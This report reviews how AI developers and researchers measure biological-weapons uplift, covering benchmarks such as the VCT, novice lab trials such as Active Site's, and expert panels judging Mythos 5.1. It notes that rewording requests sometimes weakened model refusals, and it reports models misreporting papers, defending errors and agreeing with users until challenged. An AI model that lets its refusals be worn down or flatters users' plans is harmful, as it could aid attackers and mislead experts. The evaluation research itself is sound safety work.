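Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in their system cards or risk frameworks by February 2026, according to Mueller and Donoughe. Google DeepMind sometimes used the VCT's earlier name, VMQA. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes virology questions with images alongside uplift trials, expert red teaming and several other tests. The Frontier Model Forum supported the VCT's development and helped to spread it. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that tracks models' scores, treats the VCT as the closest thing to a common standard because Anthropic describes it as "shared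 across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

Scores on the same test are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses only the VCT's text questions and warns against treating the score as a result for the full test. It also ranks the Beam model first of 13 on the HPCT, with 61%. SecureBio had measured GPT-5.5 at 64.7% on that test in April, so the ranking holds only for the models and settings in the Beam comparison.

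### Epoch AI's criticism and SecureBio's answer

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined how much developers relied on such tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), they found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They counted only questions with fixed answers that a computer could grade.

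The percentages are based on few evaluations: four of ten for Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and Berg counted four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of general laboratory questions, as one evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 54%. The ranking of the three companies is weak evidence of who tested more carefully, since Anthropic ran the most evaluations and had the lowest share in their count.

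Their main criticism, like Righetti's, was that a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks almost never capture the complications of real work. They rated the VCT well above other benchmarks. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, requires a model to find errors that the test's writers inserted into public protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version. Another common test, WMDP, resembled a textbook quiz. But even the VCT could not measure hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory.

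Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not give strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger.

AI Frontiers had drawn a much stronger conclusion from the VCT two months earlier, arguing that publicly available "virologist" models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude because a few hundred leading virologists have such skills, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That calculation assumes that a high-scoring model gives each user a virologist's abilities. Ho and Berg's reading fits the data better, since the VCT provides no evidence about users.

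SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question, and they made it a focus of SecureBio's work for 2026. But Donoughe thinks tacit knowledge matters less than many people believe, because in SecureBio's experience scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. Donoughe still calls the importance of tacit knowledge an empirical question.

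The VCT supports this for two of Sandbrink's three kinds of tacit knowledge, unwritten tips and help from other specialties, because models do well on questions that draw on both. It provides no evidence about the third kind, hands-on skill.

### What a saturated test can still show

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described the VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and errors in the answer key could hardly account for the remaining 56%. They were right, as later models have scored about 61%.

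The disagreement over whether the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is saturated comes from two meanings of the word. It can mean that a test no longer separates models from experts, or that it no longer separates models from each other, which can happen much later. The VCT reached the first point in 2024 but has not reached the second. Only the first matters to a developer trying to rule out expert-level advice, and the VCT can no longer rule that out for any leading model.

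AI Frontiers warned against a different mistake, which is responding by raising the score at which a model counts as dangerous. If a company set that threshold well above the scores of today's best models, a real virologist who took the test would fall below it and count as harmless.

A saturated test still has uses, mostly with models below the frontier. It can show when a small or freely downloadable model reaches the level that leading models reached two years earlier. This matters because nobody can withdraw a downloadable model or monitor its users. The test can also show whether removing dangerous material from the training data worked, since successful removal should lower the score. It can also show uneven progress, as when GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than earlier models on the VCT and HPCT but lower on the MBCT and WCB. SecureBio publishes the scores on a public dashboard, partly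 so that people can see when a test stops being informative.

A test built by experts can't show how far beyond them a model has gone. Donoughe explains that experts write the questions and check the answers, so once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can write a reliable answer key. SecureBio is trying tasks that are too hard for people but whose answers people can verify, such as predicting the result of an experiment nobody has done yet. Donoughe admits that this won't work for new ideas or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

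OpenAI has begun to use a similar approach. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied, so the model cannot have read them. The set is so small that, if OpenAI scored each prediction simply as right or wrong, coin tosses would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

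Another new evaluation, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project a model can run by itself, including recovering from its own mistakes. No expert score shows when this ability becomes dangerous, and OpenAI says it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for concern.

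## Laboratory trials and the dispute over hands-on skill

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it argued that the model would not enable beginners to create a biological threat because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill. Benchmarks cannot test that argument because even if a model answered every question correctly, someone who had never worked in a laboratory might still contaminate the samples or fail to notice that the cells were dying. Specialists disagree about whether such failures would stop most beginners or only delay them by a few weeks while they practiced.

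### What past weapons programmes suggest

The sceptical case comes largely from scholars who have studied how weapons programmes worked in practice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined the large American and Soviet programmes and several smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. She argued that besides money, materials and written instructions, programmes needed skills built up over years, teams whose members could fill each other's gaps, and managers who let people share what they knew. Soviet scientists who had to produce an existing weapon at a new site needed experienced colleagues as well as documents. Secrecy made all this harder because covert groups tend to limit who may talk to whom.

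Kathleen Vogel applied similar reasoning to newer biotechnology in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). One of her cases was a 2002 experiment in which American researchers made a virus from synthetic DNA. Many commentators took the published paper as a sign that others could soon do the same. Vogel found that the paper did not convey the craft skills the work depended on, which the laboratory had developed over many years.

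If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a chatbot mostly supplies more of the information that failed programmes already had. But both books appeared before chatbots, and they compare written documents with human teachers. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two because, unlike a document, it can answer follow-up questions about a failed experiment, but it cannot guide a beginner's hands. Some of the historical programmes also aimed to produce weapons in military quantities, so an attacker who needs far less may face fewer obstacles than they did.

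In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research into AI and concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. Aidan Peppin works at Cohere, which develops language models, and most of the co-authors work at universities and research institutes. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment, specialist skills and a way to release the agent, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that had linked better information to success at those later stages. They wanted researchers to analyse every stage of an attack, not just models' knowledge of biology.

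The review gives stronger evidence that researchers had measured little than that the models were safe. It covered four studies of access to information, all on models from 2023 and early 2024. The MIT classroom exercise had no internet-only group, and the RAND and OpenAI planning studies could easily have missed a modest effect. In the fourth study, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant, yet Peppin and colleagues describe every comparison with the internet as non-significant. Gryphon was involved in three of the four studies, so they were not fully independent of each other.

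### The case against relying on inexperience

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, think that a model can put much of the necessary know-how into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Drawing on that case and on past efforts to document how people produce viruses, they listed the elements of a successful technical project that a model could describe in writing. They questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering the same virus Vogel had discussed. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

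The conversations support the narrower conclusion that the models could describe the work to people who knew what to ask. No novice followed the instructions. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined individual can sometimes master difficult practical work, but that work was chemistry, and we cannot infer from one success how many others tried and failed.

Anthropic made a more cautious case in September 2025. It argued that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. It said a sufficiently advanced model could point to reliable sources, pass on advice that is otherwise hard to find, and interpret data immediately. Anthropic accepted that it would worry less if tacit knowledge were enough to stop any novice, but said that only a large laboratory experiment could properly test whether it was.

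A year later, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak went further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that critics treat easily learned skills and rare expert judgement as a single barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole protocol in weeks to months. They say that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but think the simplest path to misuse does not require it.

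Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year. Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers, equipment and colleagues. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, the situation that matters most to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

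### Small trials before 2026

Anthropic's first positive results came from planning exercises. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

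Unlike most of RAND's teams in 2023, these participants did not have to get around refusals, and they had a much better model. Their results are good evidence that Opus 4 improved written plans, although the groups were small. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies for a real attempt because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people attempted fairly basic procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. That is a fair reading for basic procedures, but not for harder ones. The trial was also a poor test of uplift, since a model cannot add much when the control group already succeeds.

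Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested a somewhat harder task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of its users would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

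The staff's observations were the more useful part of the Los Alamos pilot. While preparing the study, the staff tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech, and it often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The text-based o1 seemed to fix that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should focus on how a model helps or hinders people, because participants differ too much for tests of statistical significance to be worthwhile.

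### The Active Site trial

When that advice appeared in December 2025, Active Site had already finished a much larger trial designed to test for statistical significance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI in 2024 for relying on an untested argument about hands-on skill.

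People with quite different views and interests contributed to the study. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Vogel sat on the advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. The board advised on the design and authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

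Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biology-related fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants took a four-hour course on using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The model group could use any of the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

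Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

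The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The other two were a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
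|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure, which Active Site had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Models did not improve it.

### What the counts can rule out

The percentages in the bottom row represent four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without. If one more person had succeeded with models and one fewer without, the model group would have been ahead, 6.5% to 5.3%.

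The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% to 17% for the model group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fourfold increase in the number of novices who complete the core tasks, but it cannot rule out a doubling. With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 model users would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant under the trial's test.

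Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes, planning for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The experts and forecasters in a companion survey also expected higher rates than the trial found. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Such an effect would have raised the share of novices who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase large enough to matter for security.

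Active Site's own summary gives a narrower range, from 0.69 to 2.4. This range comes from a statistical model, fitted after the trial, that uses results from all five tasks in its estimate for the core three. This is a sensible way to get more out of sparse data, but it assumes that AI models help in broadly similar ways across tasks, and the cloning and cell culture results give some reason to doubt that.

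Individual ability seems to have mattered a great deal. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have succeeded at both. The actual figures were at least 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same few people tended to succeed at the hardest tasks. RAND's 2024 study had similarly suggested that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot.

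The success rates could overstate or understate what a real attacker would achieve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to join the steps into one continuous project, so a real novice would face a harder task. But a real attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, study at home and recruit friends, none of which the trial allowed.

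### Help with cells, but not with cloning

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 succeeded without them, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who met the trial's attendance standard, the difference was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with models and 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

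A significant result on one task, in only one of two analyses, could still be luck. Partial progress gives more evidence that the models helped. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

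The results across tasks don't fit well with a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves cell culture, and models seem to have helped. The model group did slightly worse at cloning, even though cloning includes a good deal of planning that people can do at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful.

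Researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports their analysis. Before starting the laboratory part of the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 participants who used a model, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so most of the failures seem to have happened during the laboratory work.

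Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 people who could still have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice.

The reanalysis weakens the claim that poor hands-on skill explains the trial's result, but skill was still an obstacle, since 17 of 29 people failed even with the right pieces and the right method. Those 29 may have been more careful or capable than the rest; if so, others given the correct plan would have done worse. Rodriguez and colleagues looked only at the model group. In the original study, the model and internet groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so the models were probably about as good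 a guide as the internet.

Participants' opinions of the models give the sceptics further evidence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique helps more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

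Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images did not do significantly better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

### Why the computer-based study found so much more

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published their study of novices working at a computer, which found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The lower bound of their confidence interval, 2.63, is just above the upper bound of Active Site's range for a typical laboratory task. The two estimates measure different things, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

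The improvement was statistically significant on nearly all of the eight sets of tasks. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models did about four times as well as the internet-only group. A gain was hard to detect on a long virology exercise, one of the more realistic tasks, because every participant received the published paper that described the underlying method. The internet-only group therefore already had the most useful source, while the models did not have the paper and had to look for suitable literature.

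The scores behind the fourfold figure were low. A blog post titled *Novice Uplift?* puts average accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time.

The most important difference from the laboratory trial is that a model can complete a written task by itself. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so a novice could have improved just by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the steps by hand.

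The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner at the bench has to do all of that before asking for help, and may not recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think this may be one reason why tests built by experts overstate how much models help novices.

The two studies also counted success differently, which widened the gap further. Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately, so a mistake on one did not affect the next. Active Site's main measure required success at three tasks, and a wrong choice early in the cloning work could waste weeks before anyone noticed.

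Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similarly large effect on written work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts using only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% in the model group, or 2.7 times as high.

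AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and mentions no control group for this finding. In Active Site's trial, 55% of people without any model succeeded at cell culture, so success with a model does not by itself show that the model helped. People who persist with an experiment may also ask the model more questions, which would link heavier use to success even if the model did not help.

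### Newer models and the use of the results

No research group seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. The trial's participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before it ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, at least in cloning, though perhaps not much more in virus production, which depends less on good planning. The 2025 result therefore probably understates how much current models can help novices, but the size of the gap will be unknown until someone repeats the trial.

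Automation could make hands-on skill less of a barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its materials, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner points out that the research does not show that novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

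Developers have given more weight to results that suggest danger than to those that suggest safety. Anthropic counted its planning trials towards the decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, even though the trials involved few people and no laboratory work. It did not take reassurance from its 2024 laboratory trial, which found no uplift. This makes sense for a company that has to rule out a danger before relaxing its precautions.

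The Active Site result gives developers little basis for removing safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns "significant" help to people with basic technical training, and because the trial could not rule out a doubling, it cannot show that a model falls below that threshold. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Before the results came out, Anthropic said they would inform its assessment of risk, but in August 2026, six months after their release, it described its newer Fable 5 model as capable of giving attackers significant uplift.

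The trial gives more support to OpenAI's 2024 decision. Models better than o1-preview did not greatly increase what novices could do at the bench, so OpenAI was probably right that o1-preview would not have either. But its reasoning may have been partly wrong. OpenAI had pointed to hands-on skills that a model could not replace, while many people in the cloning task failed because they entered the laboratory with the wrong plan. Better models can correct a wrong plan much more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells.

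Righetti, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, but thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters that block dangerous answers probably take months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to make them block fewer legitimate questions.

Trials also take much longer than the gap between finishing a model and releasing it. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Righetti thinks finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the LAB-Bench benchmark cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million. He proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a company could then tighten the safeguards on a model it had already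 released, unless it was a model that people can download and keep.

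## Expert assessment of help to skilled users

A trial of novices can produce a clear result, such as whether the cells in a dish survived. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI models help trained scientists, although Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns them. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace the scarce specialists a team would need to create a novel weapon. Developers judge this largely by having experts work with a model for hours or days and then assess its reasoning.

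### Why help for experts is hard to measure

Judging advice to an expert takes someone who knows the field at least as well as that expert, whereas any biologist can see whether a beginner's experiment worked. Anthropic reserves the top score on its rating scale for insights that few experts could provide. A grader who isn't one of those few may be unable to tell such an insight from a plausible mistake, and those experts are hard to find.

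A trial must also stop short of creating a real danger. Active Site could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses because beginners need much the same laboratory skills to work with either. An idea for a new weapon has no harmless version that would show whether it works. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, described a "near-total dearth" of suitable test cases, meaning problems that demand world-class expertise, have clear criteria for a right answer and are safe to disclose.

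Evaluators can publish less when a model's answers are more dangerous. In April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation based on chat transcripts that scientists had shared. In them, leading chatbots discussed how to spread an agent over a city, ranked animal diseases by the damage they could do to farming, and proposed a new toxin. Other chats contained information that an expert considered too dangerous to share.

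The transcripts are good evidence that public models would discuss these subjects with scientists in detail. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because they can't show whether the advice would have worked or what the same scientists could have found without a chatbot. The withheld passages may be the most important ones, and readers have to rely on an expert's account of them.

### Three scientists and GPT-5.5

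SecureBio used the conversational method on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had a week's access to two pre-release versions with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. Three team members talked to the models for about 22 hours in total to assess how readily the models answered dangerous questions and how extensive their knowledge was. All three had PhDs, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology.

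In one conversation, a scientist described a set of samples and a research aim and asked what experiments to do. The model's proposals largely matched a study that researchers had done but not published. The model also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. This is stronger evidence than an expert's general impression, because the model could not have read the study and the scientist had a real research plan to compare with its answer. However, this is only one example, and SecureBio does not suggest the study was dangerous.

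The model also made mistakes, such as misreading a published paper and continuing to defend its false conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. An expert who knows the paper can catch such an error in a few minutes, but a beginner might never notice it.

The models usually discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical details. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits how much they can help a novice. But the models could identify the steps where a project was likely to stall, suggest a direction for research and explain how to use biological design software. An experienced attacker might still benefit from this help, and may need little more because they already have the practical skills.

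The conclusion about novices depends on the models continuing to refuse. The scientists found that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal, and they did not systematically try to get around the safeguards. Refusals also made it hard for two of the three scientists to assess the models' knowledge of virology in their own specialties, so the assessment is least informative about the subjects that matter most. The assessment involved about seven hours per person, covered two model versions and had no comparison group, so SecureBio could say only that the models "may" help experienced actors.

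### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reduces the problem of refusals by giving its experts a version of the model without the usual safeguards. During 2026, it found judgements about novel weapons harder to make. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams produce such weapons, and rated the risk as low but substantially uncertain. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 also fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

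That description of Mythos 5 is very close to the "significantly help" wording that Anthropic had dropped from CB-2 in late May. The model still might not have met the old threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Vetted organisations can use it, while the public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic ran two automated tests for CB-2 with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, a model uses RNA sequences and their measured scores to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with experience in machine learning and biology, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. In the second, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 also passed that test.

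Anthropic treats these tests as early indicators, because a model would need these skills, and many others, to design a new weapon. The basic RNA test may understate the model's ability. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had a longer time limit, twice the token budget and reports of eight earlier attempts. Because the model passed both tests, the decision about CB-2 depended on human judgement.

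A panel of specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They then rated how much it had helped them:

| Uplift score | Meaning | Ratings of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search | One chemistry expert |
| 1 | Like a junior specialist with one or two years' experience | Not reported |
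| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields | Median of the biology experts |
| 3 | Like consulting a knowledgeable specialist | Two chemistry experts |
| 4 | Rare insights that few experts could provide | Nobody |

The experts considered most of the resulting scenarios largely feasible. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. The empty top row is most relevant to CB-2, which concerns help at the level of a world-leading specialist.

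Anthropic also used a beneficial task as a safe substitute for weapons work. Frontier Design Group, one of the consultancies behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, ran an exercise that paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

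The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, but that the specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

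This result is in some tension with the conclusion that the model cannot replace scarce experts, but with only five teams it is weak evidence either way. Even if the two specialist teams had finished first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because five teams form ten possible pairs. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but in RAND's 2024 study a team's opinion of its chatbot was a poor guide to its score.

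In a third exercise, scientists on a fellowship at Anthropic tried to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory and operational details. The fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

Anthropic identified four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2:

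- It rarely had new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
- It gave estimates with unwarranted confidence and wrote plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

These faults are sensible reasons for finding that the model cannot replace a specialist. A team recruits a leading expert partly to be told when its plan won't work, and a model that agrees until challenged is little use for that. But the faults are weaker evidence that the model can't substantially help a team that already has good scientists, who can catch its mistakes and still save time.

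The evidence is also limited because the experts used an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. The finished model showed similar faults, so Anthropic kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence. It also gave Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor broader biological safeguards than weaker models have. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should define such middle cases in advance, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles.

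### Few experts and no outside verdict

That September, an outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it objected that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts and that no third party had checked it.

The first objection is strongest for chemistry, where only three experts rated the model and their scores ranged from 0 to 3. None gave it a 4, but if they were a random sample of such experts, up to 63% of all such experts could still give it a 4, at 95% confidence. A larger panel would reduce this uncertainty and help explain the disagreement. The expert who gave a 0 may, for example, have worked on a harder problem or been less skilled at using the model.

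*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment, says the CB-2 evaluations have gone from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones. That description is a little harsh, since the experts used a scale written in advance and independent specialists graded the crop exercise. But Anthropic does not say what pattern of ratings would have put the model over the threshold, although McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting such limits in advance.

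The objection about third parties needs some qualification, because outsiders took part in much of the work. Dyno graded one of the automated tests, Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise, and external experts joined the red teaming. But none of them published a separate verdict on whether the model had reached CB-2. For AI research, by contrast, METR tested the model and reported findings consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

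SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report describes how an outside assessor could check the company's judgement about biological risk. The assessor would see all the unpublished data behind that judgement, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. This would suit biology well, because readers could learn, without seeing the dangerous material, whether an independent specialist agreed. The assessor would still depend on the company for complete data, and could not make up for experiments the company had not done.

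Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an external review of its risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Others want governments to carry out such reviews. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

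### Testing models against threats that experts keep private

Anthropic's experts looked for good ideas without knowing what those ideas would be. Esvelt proposed giving testers a specific danger to look for, one that a few biologists already understand but have not made public.

He had a rare chance to try this in late 2024, when a group of scientists was about to publish a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. They had begun as sceptics but concluded that releasing such bacteria could be catastrophic. Because the report was still unpublished, models could not have learned this conclusion in training, and he could mark their answers against it.

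Esvelt gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released mirror bacteria. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two had only the web. The Claude group averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the web group averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36. Claude's statements that the bacteria could not grow misled people most often.

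Esvelt, who knew the answer, then questioned the models himself while trying not to give it away. Sonnet's summary of the conversation scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 and stood by its mistake even when he repeatedly asked it to explain. From this he suggested four stages of ability:

1. The model cannot reason correctly about the threat, even with an expert who knows of it.
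2. It reasons correctly when such an expert guides it.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know of it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone without training.

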